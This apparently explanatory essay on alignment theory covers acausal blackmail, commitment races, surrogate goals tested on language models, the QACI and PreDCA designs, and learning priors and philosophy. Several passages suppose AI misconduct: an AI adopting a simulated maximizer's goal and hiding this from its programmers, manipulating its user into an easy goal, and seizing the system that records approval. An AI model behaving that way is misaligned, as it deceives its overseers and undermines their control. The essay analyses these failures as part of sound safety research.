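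The shares also depend on what other agents do. Threatening everyone is a waste of effort if nearly everyone refuses, so a widespread policy of refusal should reduce q as well as s. An AI that expected many similar AIs to reason as it did would have more reason to refuse. But it can never observe distant threateners, so its estimates of q and s come almost entirely from its prior. Two AIs with different priors could therefore follow opposite policies forever.

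### Why extrapolation raises the stakes

A distant agent would find it hard to threaten an AI that cared only about keeping one warehouse tidy, because the agent couldn't reach the warehouse. An AI that acts for everyone is easier to threaten. If people would care on reflection about suffering wherever it occurs, the agent could create people in its own galaxy and threaten to hurt them. If people also came to care about chickens and simulated minds, it could threaten those too. The kind of moral progress that extrapolation is meant to capture would therefore give the agent more to threaten.

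The AI might also give in before it knew what people wanted. Suppose that in its first week it decides to hand over a tenth of the galaxies it could reach, and rewrites itself so that it can't back out. It could not undo the deal even if it later learned that Maria and everyone else would have refused after ideal reflection. Arbital gives a worse example, in which an AI models a paperclip maximizer and concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. An AI that gave in to this demand would stop extrapolating human values.

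This is one reason for Arbital's advice that early systems should not model distant superintelligences at all. In the game above, an AI that never thinks about threateners loses the same amount, 10q, as one that refuses, and it doesn't need to estimate q or s. It also misses any deals that would benefit both sides, but it could consider those later.

A commenter objected that an AI with enough computing power to model such minds would already be thinking about how to think, so designers would have to make sure it judged its own robustness correctly whether or not it thought about aliens. The reply was that designers might build a very intelligent AI but limit what it tries to do with that intelligence, while a hostile mind simulated inside it might have no such limits, even if it was smaller.

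### Refusal and commitment races

Yudkowsky replied to Roko that an agent should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all blackmail. *Roko's basilisk* also recommends a credible commitment to refuse, but notes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail. Part of the difficulty is telling a threat from a hard bargain. Someone who demands $6 of a shared $10, and will otherwise leave both sides with nothing, might be a blackmailer or might sincerely believe $6 is fair.

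Yudkowsky's method works in either case. If he thinks $5 is fair and someone demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then gets just under $5 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more. But about one time in six, both sides get nothing, even if the disagreement was honest.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about agents that try to commit first. He calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to anyone whose threat is credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

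The advantage of going first here comes from committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, and has little to do with which agent acts earlier in time. Thinking for longer can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. He imagined two AIs that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair split, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

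Yudkowsky replied that only agents who foolishly give in to apparent commitments would get into such races. His 5/6 rule removes the reward for committing to an unfair demand. But it deters only agents that expect it, and an agent that committed before thinking of the rule would not expect it. *The Commitment Races problem* adds that a value-aligned AI caught in many such fights might be worse than a paperclip maximizer. This could happen if its opponents attacked the things people care about. Kokotajlo was not certain that races would be a big problem.

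### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to make their disagreements less destructive. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, no matter how they would have bargained before. Their later work, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), is about how to infer such improvements without first working out which equilibrium the players would reach.

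One example is a surrogate goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. In the numerical game, Maria would still lose 5 if she paid, but she could lose nothing instead of 10 if she refused a threat.

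The agent must respond to both threats in exactly the same way, or Alice will have a reason to go back to the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested three ways of achieving this in language models, using 101 scenarios. These were a simple prompt, fine-tuning, and a three-step method in which a model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh context. Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step method was close behind, and the prompt did far worse. The three-step method changed the models' other behavior least. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper came out. In the tests, models could only give in or refuse.

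Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get a similar effect by having the players settle their dispute in a substitute game. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so normally wouldn't concede. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the result determine their actual moves. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8.

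| What the players choose | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs in the substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the strategy of the game unchanged, so the players should choose as they did before. Neither can end up worse off, and each loses 2 instead of 9 if they collide.

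Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Improvements were much more common when the players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read one another and renegotiate when their demands conflict. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent has its own reason to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded.

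All of these methods still require getting early choices right. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that AIs or their developers could rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The group also says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

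That timing is awkward for value extrapolation. Maria doesn't care whether a stranger burns money, and a thousand years of reflection probably wouldn't change that, so an AI that acted only on her extrapolated wishes would have no direct reason to care either. She might want the AI to act as if it cared, but the designers would have to add the surrogate goal before they could find out whether she did. Distant agents would also have to predict that the AI had the goal, since it couldn't show them. The substitute game is even harder to use at a distance, because the players can't exchange papers or payments.

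### Acausal normalcy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that discussions of acausal trade focus too much on deals and threats between two agents. He argues that a civilization should ask what norms many separate civilizations could all accept. It could do this without simulating any of them, by reasoning about which norms would survive everyone's reflection. In his view, human moral philosophers have long done something similar. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects the norms to be familiar, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or interfering with their part of the universe.

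A norm against blackmail would fit this picture. If most civilizations followed it, both q and s would be small and the AI would seldom have to choose between paying and refusing. But Critch does not think that AIs would automatically discover or obey such norms, and he says that the norms don't solve AI safety. One objection to his argument is that very powerful agents have less to gain from cooperating and are also the most able to carry out a threat. If the AI gave weight to the size of the harm, even a small share of these agents could matter more than a large number of peaceful civilizations.

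### Wyeth's case for updating first

Although UDT does best in the simple threat game, Wyeth argued in 2025 against building an updateless AI, because its original prior may be much worse than what its builders already know.

In Wyeth's example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000 if the agent would have turned down the $10 on tails. An agent that chooses its policy before the toss should turn the money down, since this is worth $500 on average and taking it is worth $5. Wyeth accepts that an agent would want to bind itself in this way before future tosses. But he thinks an agent that already knows the coin landed tails when it first hears of the bargain does best to take the $10. He also asks what should happen if the predictor keeps returning to demand another $10 over the same toss.

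The same problem can arise with threats. Suppose an AI starts by giving 60% to universe A and 40% to universe B. Agents in A will inflict a harm of 10 unless they predict that the AI would give up 5 if it found itself in B. The AI then learns for certain that it is in B. An AI that updates on this keeps its 5, because the agents making the threat are not real. An updateless AI still uses the original probabilities, which give an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6 for refusing and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for giving in, so it gives up the 5. If it had started with a 1% chance of A, the expected losses would have been 0.1 for refusing and 4.95 for giving in, so it would have refused.

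Wyeth calls such payments a tax on our universe that goes to universes the AI's builders know they don't live in. He considers this an alignment failure, since the builders care about what happens here. He compares the problem to the malign prior, and thinks builders should want agents that keep updating at least until they are smarter and know more than we do. Builders could prevent an AI from modifying itself until then, or design it not to want to, for example by making it trust only its designers to change its code.

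An AI that updates remains exposed to the threateners counted in s. If it uses evidential decision theory and concludes that someone has threatened it, it will give in, and threateners who predict this will have a reason to threaten it. Wyeth thinks the real world now contains essentially no problems of this kind, so an updating agent loses little. His argument is weaker for a future in which AIs can read one another's code, but designers could try to make the AI wait before it thinks about distant agents at all.

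Waiting also carries the risk Kokotajlo described, that other agents might commit first. However, an AI that commits early has to rely on a prior nobody has been able to check, and it can't yet know what the people it serves would consider worth giving up. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

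## Two designs that write the machinery down

An AI can postpone thinking about distant agents, but from the start it needs a prior and a way to make decisions. Two projects have tried to specify much of this in advance, in the same mathematics as the AI's goal. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) locates a person through a file on her computer. PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) locates her by working out who caused the AI to exist. Both have to handle simulators and malign hypotheses that feed an AI false evidence.

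### How QACI finds a person

Leake and Persson developed QACI at the research organization Orthogonal and give its mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* (2023). Suppose Maria generates several gigabytes of random bits and opens the file. In the real world she sees noise and does nothing. If she had found a question there, she would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer. The formula defines that answer. As with Christiano's 2012 goal, the AI has to guess the result, but the formula locates Maria in a whole world instead of fitting a program to recordings of her.

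Orthogonal chose a file because a file is only a string of bits, which makes it easier to define than anything people value. According to *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, even telling an AI to maximize diamonds would require a definition of "diamond" that worked whatever the laws of physics turned out to be.

Leake explains the search in a companion dialogue, using the Game of Life as a toy universe. Suppose a row of four cells holds the file 1011. A program f takes the whole grid and splits it into the file and everything else. A program g combines everything else with any four bits to make a full grid again. Inserting 0110 gives the world as it would have been with a different file, and f must be able to find 0110 there.

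Many pairs of programs can do this, so the formula weights them. In outline,

weight of (f, g) = simplicity × shared past / running time,

where simplicity is higher for shorter programs, and shared past measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original. A program could cheat by containing the file itself, but it would then be gigabytes long and get almost no weight.

### One file and two worlds

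The AI rates an action a by adding up its scores across candidate worlds. If Maria's answer in each world w settles on one scoring rule, this simplifies to

Score(a) = the sum over all w of P(w) × L(w) × u(a, w),

where P(w) is the prior weight of the world, L(w) is the total weight of the ways to find the file there, and u(a, w) is the score from 0 to 1 that the answer gives the action.

Suppose there are two candidate worlds. World A contains the real Maria. In world B, aliens have forged her file and written the answer themselves. The numbers in this example are invented.

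| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ease of finding the file | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Share of the total weight | 87% | 13% |
| Score for closing the farms | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score for keeping them open | 0.2 | 1 |

With these shares as weights, closing the farms scores 0.78 and keeping them open scores 0.30, so the AI closes them. If the aliens made their file a hundred times easier to find, world B would have 94% of the weight and the AI would keep the farms open.

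The aliens can also win with 13% of the weight if Maria's preference is mild. If she scored closing at 0.6 and keeping at 0.5, the totals would be 0.52 for closing and 0.57 for keeping. One critic suggested picking one world at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following the answer there. That would give Maria an 87% chance of getting her way in the mild case, but also give the aliens a 13% chance in the original case, where averaging gives them none.

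### From one week to a long reflection

The formula always starts by asking Maria the same thing, which is how to score actions well. If she needs more than a week, her answer can be mathematics that runs the formula again with a new message in the file, so that one week's Maria can leave notes for the next. She could arrange the weeks in a network, so that if a truck hit her in one of them, the work would continue in the others. Leake regards this as an implementation of CEV.

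She could chain enough weeks together to fill a thousand years, but every week begins with the same woman on the same day, knowing only what she knew then and what she reads in the notes. Restarting each week keeps her in familiar surroundings, which Christiano's simulated person lacked, but she can't grow up over fifty years in the way Yudkowsky imagined.

Another difficulty is that her answers can refer to the formula that interprets them. If Maria always gave the opposite of the formula's output for the same question, the formula would have no consistent value. The same critic argued, citing Tarski's theorem, that the language of her answers must be weaker than the language that defines QACI.

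### What QACI fixes by hand

| Choice | What the formula says |
|---|---|
| Candidate worlds | Anything a universal quantum computer could run |
| Prior over worlds | Read the computer's starting tape as a binary number N and give it a weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)² |
| Weight of each moment | Proportional to 1/(n + 1)² for step n of the computation |
| Finding a file | Favor short, fast programs and the closest matching moment |
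| Recognizing our world | Find two large sets of data, one from before the question file and one from after it |
| Combining answers | Average them, or possibly use a bargaining rule |
| Uncomputed facts | Leave them to the AI |

Each bit added to the starting tape roughly doubles N, which divides a world's weight by about four. Under the universal prior, an extra bit divides it by about two. The data for recognizing our world might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code.

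The weight of each moment determines how much an observer counts. Leake calls this quantity "realityfluid", meaning how real something is, not how likely we think it is. Halving the weight at every step would make anything late in a universe count for almost nothing. Under the rule in the table, the millionth step still gets about a trillionth of the weight of the first. Leake prefers the square to other powers because it is simple and "at some point you just have to pick something". A reader objected that simplicity hardly justifies the choice.

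No evidence would lead the AI to correct badly chosen weights, because the weights are part of the goal itself, like the prior in Christiano's 2012 goal. Maria could notice the problem during her reflection, since the formula gives her answer access to the world and location it is considering. But she can change only the scores from her world, not the weight her world receives.

Leaving uncomputed facts to the AI makes some errors easier to repair. The AI can improve its guesses about Maria's answer as it learns more mathematics, or ask people for help. But Leake and Persson don't say how it should assign those probabilities.

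Like Christiano's ratings of actions, the formula doesn't require a choice between causal and evidential decision theory. The AI outputs one action, perhaps a computer command, and halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI. A commenter replied that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work, so designers could not start with a weak system and gradually increase its abilities.

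### The attacks Leake expects

An AI that talked to Maria might manipulate her into giving it an easy goal. QACI prevents this by fixing the opening question and placing her answer before the AI's launch. Like Christiano's simulation, the formula takes no input from the AI.

A later AI might fill the future with false answers for the search to find. The formula therefore uses only the closest matching moments, which Leake hopes will mostly contain Maria's own answers. Leake and Persson also require every answer to carry a signature, a long code that Maria can compute but that would take too much computation for the AI and the search programs. Otherwise, a search program could generate an answer instead of finding one. They suggest using a signature that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers.

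Leake is less worried about accidental matches, which should act like random noise in the average. Hostile matches are harder to deal with. If every quantum outcome happens somewhere, an alien superintelligence might generate random files until some branch of its universe contained Maria's. Leake asks someone who understands physics better to check this. She hopes Maria will find a good decision theory during her reflection, or that a bargaining rule called Rose will limit what hostile scoring rules can gain from threats.

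Maria can't help much if the aliens' world outweighs hers, because the AI would then mostly follow the aliens' answer. Leake also has no solution if someone launches a dangerous AI during one of Maria's weeks.

### PreDCA's search for the AI's makers

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA in 2022, and Leake took from it the idea of serving the user as she was before the AI's launch. PreDCA needs no file. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for its own precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing. Maria is a precursor because she could have left the AI switched off.

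Anyone simulating the AI is a precursor for the same reason. The AI therefore discards every hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This would exclude the aliens in world B however simple their universe was. It might not exclude human descendants who ran simulations, since they would pass as human.

The definition may miss the aliens if a hypothesis says that they were certain to create the AI, because supposing that they didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also checking less specific versions of each hypothesis, which leave open whether the aliens create the AI. She had no concrete plan for the classifier that would tell humans from aliens.

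Once it has found Maria, the AI has to infer what she wants. It rates each possible utility function U by

rating(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, and Pr(U) is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would achieve U at least as well as Maria's does. Suppose "reduce animal suffering" takes 100 bits to describe and only one policy in 2^150 does as well by it. Its rating is 2^50. The goal "do exactly what Maria does" fits her perfectly, but if it takes 400 bits to describe and one policy in 2^400 achieves it, its rating is only 1.

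Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, answers the common objection that people have no utility function by comparing human values to the sun's center of mass. Nobody can define that point exactly, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use it.

PreDCA has no stage where anyone reflects. The AI considers Maria's whole policy, including how she would respond to arguments she has never heard, so her later conclusions might still affect the result. But the AI would have to decide whether a change of mind in year 600 revealed what she had wanted all along or was a mistake. It would decide using the rating, which favors the simpler explanation, whereas QACI would leave the decision to Maria.

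### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

To find its precursors, the AI needs to know which programs a universe is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, provides a test called the bridge transform. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if a different result would have required something physical to be different. A calculator that shows 56 is computing 7 × 8, because a different product would have changed the display.

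Kosoy says this test fails with ordinary probabilities because it counts nearly every program as running. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions, and judges a plan by its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose the chance that Maria would endorse a plan is between 30% and 70%, and the plan is worth 10 if she would and nothing if she wouldn't. The AI uses the 30% figure and values the plan at 3.

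A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world and the computations in it, with no special place for the AI, whereas a hypothesis under the universal prior has to predict the AI's inputs. It matters only whether a computation runs at all, so a million copies of the AI should count no more than one.

Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, share most of their evidence and have similar priors. Anyone who simulates the AI closely has to simulate Maria too, because the AI is watching her. If Maria also reasons as a physicalist, she should take the simulation as seriously as the AI does, so the AI would hold no strange belief that she would reject.

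A rough copy of Maria might be enough for a simulator. Kosoy replies that the AI's detector could accept rough copies as the user, but such a copy might still disagree with the real Maria in year 600. Kosoy also doesn't know whether people are physicalist agents or how closely Maria's prior would match the AI's.

### Metacosmology and an atheist prior

Kosoy uses "metacosmology" to mean reasoning about which universes contain simulators and what they would simulate. A critic found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy replied that this is only because nobody knows metacosmology yet, and that people might take simulators much more seriously if it could explain the exact values of some physical constants.

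The critic also asked why an AI couldn't discover physicalism for itself, as Kosoy had. Kosoy thought this might help against simulators but create another danger, because the AI's new physicalist hypothesis could itself be an agent with its own goals. She had not worked out a detailed example.

A blunter remedy, which Kosoy calls an atheist prior, would rule out simulators from the start. Her point about physical constants suggests that if simulators did explain the constants, an AI with this prior could never accept the explanation, much as Bostrom's AI could never accept an infinite universe. PreDCA also discards simulation hypotheses, but only when it detects a suspicious precursor. If the AI were in an alien simulation, both approaches would make it act on the false belief that it wasn't, which is the belief its designers want the original AI to act on.

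### Where the designs stand

QACI is the more complete formula. It specifies a weight for nearly everything except the AI's own reasoning, and it leaves most of the philosophy to Maria. PreDCA leaves more parts undefined, including its exact prior and its classifier, but the parts it defines commit the AI to more philosophical assumptions. If existence isn't a matter of computation, or if people's values aren't what the rating finds, Maria can't correct the mistake later. Kosoy lists this as one of PreDCA's weaknesses, since a confident AI would defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function required.

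In 2023 Kosoy revised PreDCA and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. In the new version, the AI identifies its user by the short loop of cause and effect between them, in which the user reads its screen while it watches her through a camera. It can also bargain between the possible users in different hypotheses. Kosoy described the design as an informal model, the first of three stages before anyone could build it. Kosoy now calls it Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

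The largest known fault in the theory was the monotonicity principle, which prevented an agent from placing negative value on running a computation. If a chicken's suffering is a computation, the AI could not have counted preventing it as a gain, even if Maria did. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without this restriction, and the solution seems satisfactory to Kosoy. Much of her other recent work is on the underlying learning theory, including work on predictors that may give several answers at once and, with Appel, on decisions under sets of probabilities.

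Leake later described a simpler version of QACI that drops the file and identifies the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer, though she doesn't seem to have published the full mathematics. Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and extensively checked its assumptions.

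## Learning how to reason from people

Leake and Kosoy specified by hand much of how the AIs in their designs would reason, and those AIs could never correct some of these choices. An AI might instead learn how to reason from people, much as language models learn grammar from text without anyone listing the rules. In 2020, Christiano proposed a way for an AI to learn a prior from people. Other researchers hope to teach AI systems philosophy, which would also cover decision theory and anthropic uncertainty.

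### The prior hidden in a neural network

A neural network's implicit prior depends on its design and training. The network may settle on the explanation with the smallest parameters, or the one that training reaches most easily. Christiano argued that neither is close to what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

He also argued that a reasoner who starts with a poor prior can learn a better one. His example is a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. Suppose a program that explains the data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language, and so 10,000 in this one. An interpreter for the ordinary language might take 3,000 characters, so the interpreter and the original program together would take 4,000. Because this version is 6,000 characters shorter, it gets almost all the weight.

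An interpreter is harmless, but a hypothesis can also supply a better prior by containing an intelligent agent that can work out which explanations are sensible. This creates the malign prior problem. Christiano's remedy was to start the system with a prior so good that no agent inside it could do better.

### A text that people find plausible

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes (2021) explains Christiano's proposal with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labeled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new ones are on grass. A network trained on the labeled set might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", and then get the new pictures wrong.

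The proposal is to search for a background text Z that tells people how to label the photographs. The best text is the one that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all labeled photographs,

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text, x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who takes Z as true gives that label. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is Bayes' law with human judgments in it. Nobody has to study the whole data set. People judge one text or one photograph at a time, and networks learn to imitate their judgments so that the search can cover many texts.

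In this example with invented numbers, the last two columns give the prior multiplied by the probability of labeling every photograph correctly, in millionths.

| Text | Prior | Correct on each photograph | Score after 10 | Score after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" | 1 in 100 | 90% | 3,487 | 0.27 |
| "A husky is any dog on snow" | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9 | 3.7 |
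| A page on the husky's coat, ears, tail and muzzle | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 904 | 366 |

The short description is ahead after ten photographs, but the snow rule has overtaken it by 100, because the rule does slightly better on every photograph and people's doubts about it count only once. The detailed page beats the snow rule at any number of photographs, since it predicts equally well and people find it more plausible. On a large data set, then, a sensible text must predict about as well as the best shortcut to beat it, and that may take a lot of detail.

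People then use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photographs. A second network learns to imitate those labels and labels the remaining photographs. People have already generalized from snow to grass by labeling the sample, so the network only has to label the same kind of photographs it trained on.

The second network could still fail in rare cases. Suppose it trains on 1,000 labels from people and then produces 10,000 of its own. One reader pointed out that it could give a catastrophic answer at random about once in 10,000 times. It would then have a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterward. Christiano agreed that his method ensures only good average quality and needs other safeguards against rare failures.

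Another reader asked how a system with a malign prior could learn a safe one. Agents who could influence the network's predictions would also have a reason to influence its choice of Z. Christiano's proposal is vulnerable to such influence because networks with the old prior still imitate the people and help run the search.

For value extrapolation, the labeled data might be records of people who reflected for a week or a year, and the new cases would be Maria and the others in year 600. Z would describe how people's views change as they learn. If a text stated that nobody changes their mind after the first year, people could reject it as implausible even if it fitted every record, but they couldn't check the text they preferred.

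### When the text is too long to read

Z has to contain everything useful that an ordinary network would have learned from the data, or developers will have a reason to use the ordinary network. Barnes doubts that language can always convey this efficiently. Writing down everything a vision model knows would take an extremely long text, and it is unclear how anyone could follow written instructions about how proteins fold.

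Christiano suggested two ways for people to use a text, Z, that they can't read. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that each work on part of it. In debate, two AIs argue about what to predict if everything in Z is true, and quote short passages from it to support their cases. A network could generate each passage on request, so the full text would never have to exist.

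It is harder to judge whether the whole text is plausible. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that its claims may interact in complicated ways. A text with a million claims contains about 500 billion pairs that might conflict. He also thinks people are very bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and considers this the main reason we need science.

Barnes replied that people only need to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, and that AI can help them. If they came to think the network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. This should keep the learned prior from being worse by people's own standards, but it doesn't help where people are confidently wrong.

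She also considers making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then label photographs by checking the parts marked "floppy ears" or "fluffy coat". The search for Z might mislabel the snow detector "husky", which would fit the labeled photographs just as well. People could catch this if they saw that the supposed husky detector responded to snow and not to ears or a tail. It isn't clear that notes could make a whole network this easy to understand. Christiano later came to think that Z would have to look a lot like the network itself. He said that finding such a Z seemed really hard, and might just be the original problem in another form.

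### Wei Dai's doubts about teaching by example

A good prior would not tell an AI whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, wanted an AI that could correct its own philosophical mistakes as people can. Ideally, people would first work out how philosophical reasoning should go. In an exchange with Christiano, Dai said that people might run out of time and have to teach the AI this reasoning through examples, which he considered a long shot. Christiano was less worried. He guessed, without much confidence, that humanity would do centuries' worth of further thinking before it needed to answer such questions correctly.

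In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. A proof can end a mathematical argument, but a philosophical debate may need more rounds than any limit set in advance. He compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is the last.

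Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. A person proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and gradually changes how she does both as she reads and thinks. Machine learning might learn the evaluating part fairly well, because people can rate arguments. The other two parts look very hard or impossible to learn, since there are few examples of new philosophical ideas and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads. Designers could have an AI search for the arguments that its copy of human judgment rates highest. Dai saw some chance of this working, but no way to be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster.

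Testing an AI against people's conclusions would not show whether it had learned how they reason. Suppose two AIs match Maria's conclusions on 500 philosophical questions, one because it has learned how she revises her standards and the other because it has copied her current standards. They could still disagree about what she would think of livestock farms in year 600. A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and taking actions that most of them rated acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of undiscovered, and therefore untested, problems. He would rather give the best researchers and philosophers a safe environment and as much time as they needed.

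His underlying worry is that people understand mathematics and science better than they understand what makes philosophical reasoning good. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) considers the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rival view that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. If Williamson is right, an AI that was good at other sciences might not need a special theory of philosophy. But nobody can check a decision theory the way a program checks a proof.

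### Plans for training AI philosophers

Joe Carlsmith gives a more hopeful account of teaching by example in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He calls it "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care how an AI does it.

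Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of this kind of philosophy. He is more concerned about whether they will do it. His main example is manipulation. An AI might know that Maria would approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It couldn't ask her which description was fair without also choosing how to word that question. An AI extrapolating her values would have the same problem, because her conclusions might depend on the order in which it imagined her learning new facts.

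Carlsmith recommends training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially cases where someone has to apply a principle to a new situation, and having experts rate the AIs' own attempts. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting and study what happens. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the subtler questions. He worries that preventing manipulation can't be left until later, because those early AIs could already manipulate the people working with them.

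*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, describes two further plans. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

In the first plan, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether they agree with the AIs' conclusions. The resulting AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. On a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Mistakes could accumulate. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a persuasive error that later ones couldn't detect, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be only 36%.

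The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust the most successful approach on questions whose answers can't be checked. The tests could expose a generally careless reasoner, but two AIs could make equally good forecasts and still disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem.

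### Legitimate deliberation

*Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025) proposes good reasoning itself as the target for alignment, as an alternative to CEV or a variation on it. The post builds on earlier work by Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. It begins with a definition of endorsement. Maria endorses an AI's judgment about a claim x if, for every range from a to b,

P_Maria(x | P_AI(x) is between a and b) is between a and b.

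For example, if she learned only that the AI's probability for x was between 70% and 80%, hers would be in that range too.

People can endorse the wrong things, and an AI that tried to maximize Maria's endorsement would probably find ways to exploit weaknesses in her judgment. The post therefore aims at legitimacy, meaning the kind of reasoning people *should* endorse. It lists dozens of features that may matter, including valid logic, few and simple assumptions, a credible prior, survival of attempted refutations, no motive to reach a particular conclusion, and a chance for other people to object. It doesn't reduce these to a short formula, and legitimacy may be as complex as human values. Simple theories like Solomonoff's capture part of it but leave important choices open, such as which universal machine to use.

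The AI would learn about legitimacy in training, try to reason legitimately at every step, and work with people to improve its understanding. This would affect how it responded to corrections it expected in the future. Suppose it trusts its future beliefs completely, and sees an 80% chance that people will train it to give some claim a probability of 90% and a 20% chance that they will train it to give the claim 10%. Its probability now should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Similarly, if it was sure people would conclude tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it would shut down today.

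Complete trust also gives the AI a reason to manipulate people. It could pressure Maria into approving a plan, or take control of the system that records her approval, and treat the result as evidence that the plan was right. The post's solution is for the AI to trust its future beliefs only as far as it expects to reach them legitimately. Approval it had obtained by manipulation would not be evidence for the plan.

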